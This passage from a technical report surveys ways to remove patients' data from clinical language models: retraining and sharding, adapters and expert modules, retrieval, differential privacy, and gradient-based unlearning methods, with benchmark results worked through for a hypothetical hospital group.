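With 20 shards, one withdrawal requires retraining one shard. The ten withdrawals in a month require retraining about 8 shards, and the 120 in a year require retraining nearly all 20. The table shows the group's resulting yearly computing, in full training runs.

| How often the group retrains | Withdrawals per batch | Shards to retrain per batch | Full runs per year with 20 shards | Full runs per year without shards |
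|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every withdrawal | 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 120 |
| Monthly | 10 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Every two months | 20 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 30 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Yearly | 120 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Larger batches reduce the total work with or without shards, but they also remove most of the advantage of sharding. If the group acted on each letter immediately, it would do a twentieth of the work it would do without shards. If it waits two months, sharding saves about a third, or $18,000 a year on the earlier estimate. Clinicians must test the whole system again whether one shard changed or 13. Sharding is therefore most useful to a hospital that has to act on single requests within days. Bourtoule and colleagues found that it speeds up retraining only while a batch contains fewer requests than three times the number of shards. For the group, that limit is 60 requests,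 which would require retraining 19 of its 20 shards.

SISA can reduce retraining a little further by dividing each shard into slices. The developer adds one slice at a time to the training data and saves the weights before each addition, so that retraining can restart from just before the patient's slice. If one patient chosen at random withdraws, this cuts the expected retraining work by at most a third. The developer needs storage for the saved weights and must delete any that were trained on the patient's data.

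The loss of accuracy depends on how much data each shard has for the task. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than 2 percentage points on shopping records with two possible labels, but about 19 points on a photo collection with 1,000 kinds of object. They attribute the larger loss to the small number of examples of each kind per shard. This is a concern for hospitals, because 40 patients with a rare disease spread over 20 shards leave an average of two per model. Starting from a pretrained model helps a great deal, and reduced the loss on another set of images to about 4 points with ten shards.

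Those were image and shopping models from 2019. The closest measurement for language models is in *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), which trained separate 7-billion-parameter models on maths, code and educational text, starting from a model trained on public web text. Averaging the models' output probabilities gave a mean score of 43.4 over 24 tasks. A single system trained on all the data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. The group's shards would resemble each other much more than maths resembles code, so the group would probably lose less performance by splitting its data, but it would need to measure this on its own notes.

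Sharding would also raise the group's daily running costs, because each answer requires running 20 models instead of one. For a model that clinicians use thousands of times a week, the extra computing could easily cost more than the retraining that sharding avoids.

Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping people who are likely to withdraw into small shards, so that the other shards rarely change. They warn that this may be unfair, since people from groups that models treat badly may be the most likely to withdraw. Grouping patients makes more sense where a community governs its own data. If the hypothetical community of 3,000 patients were scattered at random, its withdrawal would affect all 20 shards, whereas giving it its own shard would mean switching off only one model.

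### One adapter per shard or site

Twenty copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up a lot of storage. The group could instead keep one frozen base model and train a small adapter for each shard, hospital or department. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this design with a fictional hospital. Each adapter is trained on different records, and the software picks the most relevant adapter that the person asking has permission to use. To remove a document, the developer retrains one adapter, which has less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model.

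They tested the design on pages from 21 websites, with one adapter per site, by asking the model to complete each page. They measured perplexity, which is 1 if a model predicts a text perfectly and rises as its predictions get worse. For Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Adapter used | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The one trained on the page | 1.8 |
| The one the software ranked first | 2.4 |
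| The best available when the right one was off limits | 15.2 |
| An average of the three ranked highest | 25.8 |

Across four base models, the software chose the right adapter between 69% and 81% of the time. This accuracy would be hard to match if patients were assigned to shards at random, because a question about chest pain doesn't indicate which shard to consult. Choosing would be easier if adapters were divided by hospital or department. A score near 1 also means that an adapter has almost memorised its pages after ten passes through them, which may suit a news archive but is highly undesirable for patient notes.

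For three of the four base models, averaging the adapters' weights was worse than using one wrong adapter. Shi and colleagues also got poor results from averaging the weights of separately trained models. A hospital that wants to combine its adapters should therefore probably average their outputs, which requires running each adapter.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T, a system that lets developers remove data immediately and retrain later. S3T divides each shard into slices and trains the adapter's layers in sequence. The first layer is trained on slice 1, the next on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If a patient whose notes are in slice 3 withdraws consent, the developer switches off the third layer and every later one. The earlier layers keep working because they were not trained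 on her notes.

A withdrawal from slice 1 would switch off the layers for all the slices, so the developer trains several versions with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. If a patient in slice 1 withdraws, the 2-3-4-1 version can still use slices 2, 3 and 4. The patient's notes could therefore be out of the working model on the day the request arrives, for roughly four times the original training cost. Each switched-off layer may make the model slightly worse, though, so the developer would still have to retrain eventually.

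Before any deletions, S3T performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 59.6 on MMLU, a broad exam, after S3T and 59.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model scored 62.2 before either kind of fine-tuning, so these scores mostly reflect what it already knew and are weak evidence of how well S3T learns from clinical notes.

The shards can be as small as one person. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model for each user and add up all the changes to the weights. In symbols,

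merged weights = base weights + τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_T

where τ_i is the change learned from user i. To remove one user, the developer trains that user's copy again under identical conditions, which reproduces the same τ, and subtracts it. Removing all 500 users in one test, one after another, took 250 times less training than full retraining each time. The developer needs the user's data to do this, so a hospital would have to keep a patient's notes until it had finished the subtraction.

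Adding up hundreds of separate changes can ruin the merged model. With 100 medical papers in place of users, plain merging scored 37.4. Kuo and colleagues raised this to 80.7 by storing a mask for each paper, which marks the weights that the paper's own copy of the model had used. But a mask only helps with the task it came from, and a newly admitted patient would not have one. Masks for 200,000 patients would also need about 6,250 times as much storage as the model. The largest test merged 2,500 models, so the method looks more practical for a few hundred clinics than for individual patients.

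Whichever version a hospital chooses, it should check whether the software that selects the adapter was fitted to the patient's notes. Fleshman and colleagues fit their selector to samples of text from each group of documents. If those samples include the patient's notes, staff must refit the selector without them.

### Expert modules that a hospital can drop

A mixture-of-experts model contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains an expert alone, next to a frozen copy of a public model. The frozen copy lets the experts work together even though no owner has seen another's data. Each expert has its own row in the router, and deleting the expert and its row removes everything the system learned from that owner.

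This design takes a lot of computing to build, though an expert can later be removed without further training. Shi and colleagues trained their public model on 512 high-end processors for three days, and each owner then trained on 50 billion tokens, nearly 40 times as much text as the invented group has. A hospital could start from the published model, but it would have to find out how well an expert can learn from so little text.

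With eight experts, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for averaging model outputs. In the smaller test with four experts, it scored 47.8, between the scores of the two systems trained on all the data together. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks barely changed.

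FlexOlmo suits cases where a whole hospital or community withdraws, because its records are all in one expert. It helps much less when one patient withdraws, because the hospital must either retrain its expert without her records or give up what the expert learned from everyone else.

An expert can also leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths data, with ten attempts to complete each document. The system with the maths expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 1.6% for the maths model on its own and 0.1% for a model not trained on the documents. For private or sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

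A newer design comes closer to removing one patient's data at a time. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 neurons (small units within the model) are active for every article. A formula based on the article's title picks another 100 from a pool of 8,000. Details found in only one article tend to be stored in its own 100 neurons, where text from other articles interferes less. When the researchers stopped using an article's neurons, the model lost facts unique to that article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much as a retrained model did. The model matched a standard one on ordinary language tasks.

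This design still doesn't remove data exactly, because the shared neurons train on every article and could keep traces of any of them. Leaving a patient's neurons unused also leaves her details in the weights, and anyone who has the file and knows the formula could turn those neurons back on. The developer can permanently set them to zero, but other patients use them too. Zeroing the neurons of ten patients would wipe out about 12% of a pool this size. A year's 120 withdrawals would wipe out 78%, and five years of withdrawals would wipe out almost all of it. The design also requires pretraining a new model, so the invented group couldn't add it to its existing one.

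### Keeping patient text in a retrieval store

The surest way to keep a patient's data out of the weights is never to train on it. The group could use the published base model as it is and rely on retrieval. Staff could then delete a patient's documents and index entries in minutes, without changing any weights. Answers about other patients would stay the same, so the group would not have to revalidate the model.

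A tool like Duke's Scout searches one chart at a time, so the organist's notes never influence anyone else's care, and her withdrawal from training would require no deletion. Deletion matters more if the software also looks up other patients' similar cases, because her notes could then appear in search results for another patient.

Retrieval is not enough for some tasks. A model can summarise a chart or find a test result mainly from the text it is given, but predicting a readmission depends on patterns across many thousands of patients, which is why NYU had to fine-tune its model for that task. A hospital that gives up fine-tuning may also have to accept summaries in a less familiar style.

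*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists caches and long-term memories, besides the index and the logs, as places where information can survive. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have stored a summary of the organist's chart and could repeat her details after staff deleted the notes.

*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) proposes a similar separation for personalised assistants. Everything specific to a user is in one file, and the shared model and adapters contain nothing that identifies anyone. Deleting the file removes the user's data, but only if the developer has kept personal data out of the shared parts. Hospitals usually train on notes so that the model can use what it learns from one patient to help another, and this design prevents that.

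### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one patient can affect a model, whether or not she ever withdraws. Take two training datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain patient and the other doesn't. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

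In differential privacy, a small ε means that no one can tell much from the model about whether a particular patient's data was used to train it. δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of patients. To provide this guarantee, the software calculates each patient's contribution to a training step, scales down any contribution above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

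The limit weakens quickly for groups of patients. For k patients together, ε becomes kε and δ becomes k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, including one patient can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, leaving δ aside. For ten patients together, the factor is about 22,000 and δ grows to 8%. For the 600 who withdraw over five years, the guarantee still limits each patient's influence but puts no meaningful limit on their combined influence.

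The same arithmetic applies to a patient with many notes. If the developer protects single notes with ε = 1, a patient with 15 notes gets only the weaker guarantee of ε = 15. Hospitals should ask whether a vendor's ε applies to a token sequence, a note or a patient.

How much accuracy a model loses depends mainly on how much it learns under the limit. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an older language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 87.8% with ε = 6.7 and 90.2% without the limit. Pretraining under the limit lowers accuracy more. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model from 2025, has ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google says it performs similarly to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

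Differentially private training may reduce accuracy more on clinical records than on general text. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) found steep losses of accuracy on several medical prediction tasks, and the private models' predictions depended disproportionately on large demographic groups. That is a likely side effect of the method, because the added noise most easily hides patterns that only a few patients share.

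Differential privacy doesn't delete a patient's data from a model. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a patient's influence falls to zero only when the privacy parameter ε is zero, and a model trained that way learns nothing from anyone. Xu and colleagues agree that differential privacy doesn't carry out a later request for removal. It is most useful before removal, because it limits what the current model can leak about a patient while she waits for the next model.

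### Certified removal

Certified removal comes with a mathematical proof that the changed model is close to the retrained reference, in the (ε, δ) sense given earlier for approximate unlearning. It is closely related to differential privacy, which compares training with and without a patient. If the group had trained with a small enough ε for each patient, it could leave its model unchanged and still meet the definition of certified removal for one withdrawal, but not for 600.

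Guo and colleagues introduced the term "certified removal" in 2020, along with a method for simpler models. The method estimates how the weights would differ if a record had been left out of training, adjusts them in one step, and relies on noise added during training to hide the small remaining error. It works for models such as logistic regression, whose training error is convex, roughly a single bowl. From the slope and curvature at the bottom, the method can predict where the bottom would be without the record. A language model's training error has many low points, and leaving out one record may lead training to a different one.

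Some newer work extends such proofs to neural networks under extra assumptions. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) concludes that the guarantees don't carry over to language models in which training adjusts all the weights. Porter and colleagues consider certified methods for complex models too experimental for regulators to require soon.

A hospital could still use certified removal for part of a system. It could use an unmodified public language model to turn each note into a list of numbers, then train a logistic regression on those numbers to predict readmission. The proof would cover the regression, the only part trained on patient data. But a regression on 200,000 patients takes minutes to train, so the hospital might as well retrain it from scratch without the withdrawn patient's data, which removes that data exactly.

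### What the base model already knows

None of the designs that start from a published model can remove what its developer trained into it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that removal requests concern only the fine-tuning data. Kuo and colleagues say that exact removal is impossible for a starting model trained in some other way. FlexOlmo's public expert has the same problem.

Suppose a local newspaper ran a story about the organist's lead poisoning, and the base model's developer collected it from the web. The group could retrain without her notes, pass every check and still have a model that connects her with lead paint. She would have to raise that with the developer. The group can reduce the risk by choosing a base model whose training data is published, so that staff can search the data for her name.

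### Choosing a design

Porter and colleagues would have hospitals retrain small models fully by default, and high-risk models too where the number of deletions allows it. They would use partitions for systems that expect frequent or large deletions. Where a hospital needs strong guarantees, they recommend certified methods if feasible, and stricter testing if not. The measurements above suggest a more specific order of decisions:

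1. If the model can do its job by reading the patient's own chart, use retrieval and don't train on notes at all. This is also the safest choice for very sensitive records, such as HIV or genetic data.
2. If it has to learn from patients, work out the cost of a full retraining and how many the promised deadline requires each year. If the hospital can afford that, it should train one model and retrain on schedule. This will usually hold for adapters on models of up to about 10 billion parameters.
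3. If the model is too large for that, or requests need an answer within days, use shards with one adapter each. Have more shards than a third of the requests in a typical batch, but few enough that each still has plenty of patients with the conditions that matter.
4. If a hospital or community might leave as a whole, give it an adapter or expert of its own, whatever the others use.
5. If a leak would do serious harm and the hospital must train on the records anyway, add differential privacy with the limit set per patient. Measure what it costs patients with rare conditions, and keep retraining for those who withdraw.

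The hypothetical group, with its 8-billion-parameter model and ten requests a month, should stop at the second step for most of its patients and retrain every two months. It would keep the community of 3,000 in a separate adapter. A hospital that pretrained its own model without shards would need far more compute for each exact removal, so it has a much stronger reason to try editing the trained weights.

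## Editing a trained model to remove a patient's data

Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and trains it a little further, with a loss designed to undo what certain notes taught it. A run can take minutes, but nothing guarantees that it ends close to the retrained reference. Xu and colleagues give a general form for the loss behind most of these methods:

J(θ) = λ_f L_f(θ) + λ_r L_r(θ) + γ Ω(θ, θ_0)

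L_f falls as the model forgets the forget set, and L_r stays low while the model does well on the retain set. Ω is an optional penalty for moving away from the original model θ_0. The numbers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts.

In the earlier invented example, training on the organist's note raised the model's chance of completing "stripping lead paint from" with "organ pipes" from 0.1% to 30%. Suppose the model completes "Allergic to" with "penicillin" 50% of the time, whether or not it was trained on her note. An ideal edit would return the chance of "organ pipes" to 0.1% and keep the chance of "penicillin" at 50%.

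### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the error on a note. Gradient ascent flips the sign:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇ℓ(θ_old; note)

Each step makes the words of the organist's note, including "penicillin", less likely. The error is the negative natural logarithm of a word's probability, so it is 1.2 at 30%, 6.9 at 0.1% and 13.8 at one in a million. Because the error has no upper limit, nothing in the formula stops the process at 0.1%.

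Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a test in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Gradient ascent briefly brought the model closer to one retrained without those biographies, but then the model's general performance dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. Using a simple classifier, they show that this happens because each step keeps changing the weights by about as much as before, even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer.

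### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −L(forget set) + L(retain set)

Many of the retained notes contain "Allergic to penicillin", so training on them raises the probability of that phrase again, but hardly any mention organ pipes. The retained notes used in the run protect only the material they cover.

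KL minimisation replaces the second term with a comparison between the current model and the original:

L = −L(forget set) + average over the retain set of KL(p_original ‖ p_current)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original model split "Allergic to" between penicillin at 50%, latex at 10% and many rarer answers, the edited model should keep all of those probabilities. However, the original model also learned from the organist's notes, so applying the penalty to retained notes that resemble hers can preserve some of what it learned from her.

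Both methods still contain gradient ascent with no lower limit, so both can collapse.

### Preference-based losses

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps only the worse answer, which here is the text to forget. With r as the current model's probability for that text divided by the original model's, the loss is

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

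This is equivalent to gradient ascent with each step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1, drops to 0.18 when the probability of "organ pipes" has fallen from 30% to 3%, and is below 0.01 when the probability reaches 0.1%. The edit therefore slows down as it proceeds, although the formula contains no information about where the retrained reference would be. A very small β reduces NPO to plain gradient ascent.

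Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. With a retain term, NPO gave reasonable results on TOFU even when forgetting half the authors in the dataset, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. The weight of the retain term needs tuning. Xu and colleagues note that increasing it at first improved both forgetting and general performance, but beyond a certain point the model forgot less.

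SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. The strength of its updates depends on the probability that the current model assigns to the text, so a phrase that the model never learned well gets only weak updates.

### Steering internal representations

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts inside the model, on the activations, which are the numbers one layer passes to the next. In outline, its loss is

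L = ‖h(forget text) − v‖² + α ‖h(retain text) − h_original(retain text)‖²

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and v is a fixed random vector. When the edited model processes the organist's note, that layer should pass on something close to noise. For everyone else's notes, it should behave as before.

RMU has worked well on whole topics. Xu and colleagues report that it lowered a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity while largely preserving its score on a general exam. A patient's note is a much less distinct target. The activations for "Allergic to penicillin" are nearly the same in her note as in thousands of others, so the part of the loss that changes them for her note conflicts with the part that preserves them for the rest.

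### Teacher and student

SCRUB, from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, treats the original model as a teacher and trains a copy, the student, to disagree with it on the forget set. If d is the KL divergence between their predictions and ℓ is the ordinary training error, the loss is

L = α × average d(retain set) + γ × average ℓ(retain set) − average d(forget set)

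The student should predict something different from the teacher after the words "stripping lead paint from", but agree with it elsewhere. Training for both at once was unstable, so SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set and the retain set, then finishes with extra passes over the retain set.

Too much forgetting can also harm privacy. If other clinical models give "organ pipes" a probability of 0.1% and the edited model gives it one in a billion, an outsider can guess that someone suppressed the phrase. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a rewinding step. The developer saves a copy of the student model after every pass, then measures the final model's error on examples that resemble the forget set but were never in the training data. The developer then restores the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. A hospital could find suitable comparison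 notes for a patient with diabetes, but would struggle to find any for the organist.

### Forgetting patients from published case notes

*AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of these methods on clinical text. It uses 8,820 de-identified patient notes from published case reports, sorted into 11 disease categories. For each patient, a language model wrote four factual questions and four that required reasoning across several findings, 70,560 in all. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the notes and six of each patient's eight questions. They held out the other two to test whether a method removed the patient's information or only the answers to the training questions.

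They then used RMU, SimNPO, GradDiff and KL minimisation to remove 5% to 25% of the patients (441 to 2,205 people). In one series they chose patients at random, and in others they chose only patients with cancer, infectious or immune disease, or cardiovascular disease. A utility score from 0 to 1 measured how well the model still answered questions about the remaining patients, and a forgetting score measured how far its answers about the removed patients differed from the correct ones.

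| Method | Random patients | Cancer patients |
|---|---|---|
| RMU and SimNPO | Utility above 0.9 on factual questions and 0.75 on reasoning; forgetting below 0.15 | More forgetting in larger sets (RMU from under 0.2 to about 0.6), with heavy damage to the remaining cancer patients |
| GradDiff | Utility about 0.9 up to 15% of patients, then collapse | High forgetting; utility near zero for the remaining cancer patients |
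| KL minimisation | Forgetting above 0.9; utility near zero | High forgetting; utility near zero for the remaining cancer patients |

When the patients to be removed were chosen at random, KL minimisation appeared to make the model forget them, but only because the model repeated the same token. With 5% of patients removed, 64% of its answers to factual questions about them consisted entirely of repetition, and at 25% nearly all did. Davoudi and colleagues say GradDiff struck a good balance when 5% to 15% of patients were removed. But at 5%, its answers contained about as many of the removed patients' disease terms as those of RMU and SimNPO, so it had probably forgotten little, as had those two methods.

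The cancer results are more worrying for other patients. When RMU and SimNPO removed the data of 441 cancer patients, utility for the remaining cancer patients was about 0.83. When they removed the largest set, 2,205 patients, it fell to about 0.37, while utility for patients with other diseases stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. Most of the drop is probably damage from the edit, because the questions were about patients who stayed in the training data, and a retrained model would have been trained on the same questions. Some loss of cancer knowledge would still be natural, since only 464 of the 2,669 cancer patients remained.

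After random removals, the forgetting score on questions held back from training was only about 0.2, even for methods that had seemed to work on the questions used in training. A hospital that tested its edit with the same questions it had used to make the edit could easily conclude that a patient's data was gone when a differently worded question would still reveal it.

### What the results mean for ten withdrawals a month

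The hypothetical hospital group would take almost four years to accumulate 441 withdrawals, the size of the smallest forget set. As a share of the training data, 5% is a thousand times larger than one month's withdrawals. Editing out 10 or 20 patients should do less damage to the others because the run is shorter. But the model might not forget those patients any better, since RMU and SimNPO produced the least forgetting when the sets were small.

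Some features of the study may make editing look worse than it would be in a hospital. Case reports are public, and Llama 3's developer may well have included some in pretraining, in which case even a model retrained without a patient's note would still contain some information about that patient. The researchers also trained the model until it answered the factual questions it had been trained on almost perfectly. A model trained on 200,000 charts would memorise far less about most patients. Finally, they used one base model, and with three of the methods they changed only one layer, to match RMU's usual settings, so better tuning might improve the results.

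Davoudi and colleagues also did not compare the methods with a model retrained without the patient's note, so it is unclear what score a good edit should get. A model that had never seen the note would still answer some questions correctly from medical knowledge, so a forgetting score near 1 would be too high. The training examples placed the patient's note above each question. If the test prompts did the same, the model could have answered by reading the note, and correct answers would be much weaker evidence that it had failed to forget.

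The results are still a good reason not to tell a patient that any of these four methods has removed their data. The researchers warn that doing so would create a false sense of compliance.

### Why one patient is hard to separate from the rest

When one patient asks for deletion, the records of similar patients usually stay in the training data. An edit must therefore preserve what the model learned from them. *REMEDI* (2026), a benchmark for models that infer diseases, evaluates retention as well as unlearning. Suppose the invented group has 40 patients with lead poisoning, including the organist, and its model has learned from all of them that stomach cramps can be a symptom. The retrained reference would learn this from the other 39 and link cramps to lead poisoning almost as strongly. Gradient ascent on her note weakens the link regardless of how much of it came from her.

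A retain term repairs the damage only if the run includes notes from some of the other 39 patients. At 15 notes each, they have 585 of the roughly 3 million notes, so a random sample of 300 retained notes would have about a 6% chance of containing even one of theirs. The group should therefore choose many of its retained notes from patients with the same conditions as those who withdrew.

Before editing a model, some methods try to subtract what patients have in common. In *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025) built the MedForget benchmark from chest X-rays and their reports. They arranged 64 patients into eight invented hospitals, with four imaging studies per patient and four report sections per study, and wrote 3,840 questions about them. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter medical model on this data and removed a quarter of the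 hospitals, patients, studies or report sections.

Their own method, CHIP, involves no further training. It averages the model's activations for the patient to be removed, subtracts the average for other patients at the same hospital, and treats the difference as specific to that patient. It then removes those directions from part of the weights:

W_new = (I − QQᵀ) W_old

where the columns of Q hold the directions. The subtraction matters a great deal. Without it, when CHIP removed whole hospitals, the score for written answers about the retained hospitals fell from 52 to 21 out of 100.

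CHIP did a poor job of separating removed patients from retained ones. Before removal, the model scored about 99 on written answers about both groups. After CHIP was used to remove 16 patients, the model scored 39 on those patients and 48 on the retained ones. With GradDiff, KL minimisation and NPO, it scored between 40 and 45 on removed patients and between 46 and 51 on retained ones. Every method therefore roughly halved the model's score on retained patients, and the gap between the two groups was at most nine points. On multiple-choice questions about removed patients, the model still scored above 92% after every method, although it may have read some of those answers off the X-ray.

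MedForget also shows why an edit should cover all of a patient's training data. Wu and colleagues tried to reconstruct forgotten report sections by adding the hospital, patient and study to the prompt. Models that had unlearned only single sections or studies scored 38 to 49 on these reconstructions, compared with 33 to 42 for models that had unlearned whole patients or hospitals.

### Comparing an edit with retraining

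*Forget-MI*, the chest X-ray study by Hardan, Taratynova and colleagues that MBZUAI described, included a retrained model. The study used 6,742 image-report pairs from 1,663 people, and the model sorted them into four stages of fluid in the lungs.

Forget-MI changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts an image and its report. It pushes the embeddings of a removed patient away from those the original model gives to slightly blurred or misspelled copies, and holds the embeddings of retained patients in place. It does this both for the image and text separately and for the two combined:

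L = w_1 L_forget,separate + w_2 L_forget,joint + w_3 L_keep,separate + w_4 L_keep,joint

Each forgetting term is the negative of a distance, so a lower loss means a greater distance. Without the added noise, the method left the model performing little better than chance on new patients.

The results for removing 3% of the data were:

| Measure | Original | Retrained | Forget-MI | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
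| AUC on removed patients | 0.999 | 0.566 | 0.735 | 1.000 |
| AUC on new patients | 0.677 | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.679 |
| F1 on new patients | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.250 | 0.397 |
| Membership attack score (lower is better) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.571 | 1.000 |

SCRUB produced no forgetting here, although it had done well on images in its original tests. On removed patients, Forget-MI closed a little over half the gap to the retrained model. This lowered its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms across the four stages, to about 30% below the retrained model's. Hardan and colleagues attribute the drop to worse performance on the less common stages.

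The membership scores are too unstable to support strong conclusions. Models retrained without the removed patients' data scored 0.000, 0.769 and 0.190 for forget sets of 3%, 6% and 10%, so the attack can't establish that editing has removed a patient's data from a model.

### Removing a diagnosis instead of a patient

Some methods advertised for clinical unlearning solve a different problem. Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, make a classifier stop predicting one disease. Their method, STEU, scores each token by how strongly it is associated with that disease:

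score(t) = log₂(P(t | disease) / P(t | all notes)) × log(1 + count of t in the disease's notes)

The method picks the 256 highest-scoring tokens and retrains only their embeddings and the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into diagnoses. A forgetting loss trains the model to answer "no" for the disease, and a second loss keeps its other predictions close to the original model's.

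On hospital discharge summaries, this edit changed 201,222 of the model's 108 million parameters, or 0.19%. The F1 score for the disease it targeted fell from 0.47 to 0.0004. The average F1 score for the other diseases was 0.506 before the edit and either 0.477 or 0.504 after it, because the paper reports both figures for the same setting. Gradient ascent, which updated a hundred times as many parameters, lowered that average to 0.313.

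This would suit a hospital that discovers its codes for one disease are unreliable, the example Ait Hou and colleagues give. Using it to remove the organist's data would stop the model recognising lead poisoning in anyone. Changing the embeddings of her distinctive words would be no safer, because "organ" also appears in notes about organ failure and donation.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Dual-Strategy Unlearning for Biomedical and Healthcare Intelligence*, likewise remove a subject, surgery, from a model that answers medical exam questions. They first subtract from the forgetting step g_f part of its overlap with the training step g_r for other subjects:

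g_f − α (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

They report forgetting 82.7% of the surgical knowledge and keeping 88.5% of the rest. The subtraction could in principle help remove a patient's data too, but exam questions are labeled by subject, while the organist's note has no labels to show which parts the model could have learned from someone else.

### Models that also keep a memory store

A clinical agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and may save notes for later use. Editing its weights is not enough if the saved notes still describe the patient, because the agent can retrieve them and write the details into new notes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning*. Backflow can also occur in the other direction, if the model reproduces from its weights a detail that staff have deleted from the notes.

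The SBU method cleans the store first. It records which summaries came from which original entries. On a deletion request, it immediately blocks the entry from searches, follows the links to everything derived from it, and deletes items that no remaining entry supports. It keeps items that other entries still support, which is risky for a hospital. A ward summary built from the notes of the organist and two other patients could survive with her details in it, so the agent should rewrite the summary from the other two patients' notes.

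SBU then trains the weights with

L = L_CE(retain set) + λ T² KL(p_current ‖ p_random) on the forget set

where L_CE is the ordinary prediction error, p_random comes from a model with random weights, and the temperature T evens out the probabilities. The second term pushes the model towards uncertainty on the forgotten material, where gradient ascent would push it towards a wrong answer.

The researchers tested SBU on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with 2,000 stored entries, using exam questions in place of patient records. After they removed 100 questions, the memory store's accuracy fell from 78% to 14% on those questions and rose from 54% to 56% on the retained ones. The whole system's accuracy on the removed questions fell from 89% to 73%, compared with 92.5% on unseen test questions. Editing only the weights left accuracy on the removed questions at a similar 74%, but the membership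 signal was stronger, with an AUC of 0.583 against 0.552 for the full method. Cleaning only the store left accuracy at 86% and the AUC at 0.621.

Wang and colleagues count the fall to 73% as a success. But a model that had never seen the removed questions should do about as well on them as on other unseen questions, so SBU probably erased too much. A gap of almost 20 points could reveal which questions were removed. Deleting entries from the memory store looks more useful to hospitals than editing the weights, since staff can check directly whether an entry is gone.

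### When editing is worth it

Editing a model costs far less than retraining it. If the invented group removes 20 patients at a time, with 15 notes of 440 tokens each, the forget set has about 132,000 tokens. Ten passes over those notes and an equal amount of retained text would process 2.6 million tokens, while a full retraining with three passes would process about 4 billion. If retraining costs $8,000, as estimated earlier, the edit would cost about $5. At NYU's prices, those amounts correspond to about 11 days on eight processors for the retraining and about ten minutes for the edit. These figures are as rough as the $8,000 estimate, and tuning the settings would take several runs.

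Most of that saving disappears if a hospital can afford to retrain. Clinicians still have to test the edited model, and the group would have saved only about $50,000 a year in computing. Editing a small model may save very little. Hardan and colleagues could have retrained theirs overnight, since retraining took up to 14 hours and editing took four to five. Editing makes much more sense for a hospital like NYU Langone, which pretrained its own model and may have no other way to change the weights before a legal deadline.

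Editing makes most sense for the group as a stopgap. A patient who withdraws just after the data freeze waits up to 12 weeks for the next retrained model, and anyone with access to the current one might extract her details in the meantime. If a recall test shows that the model completes her note with "organ pipes" 30% of the time, an edit could cut that risk within days. For a patient whose test finds nothing, an edit would remove little and could harm the model.

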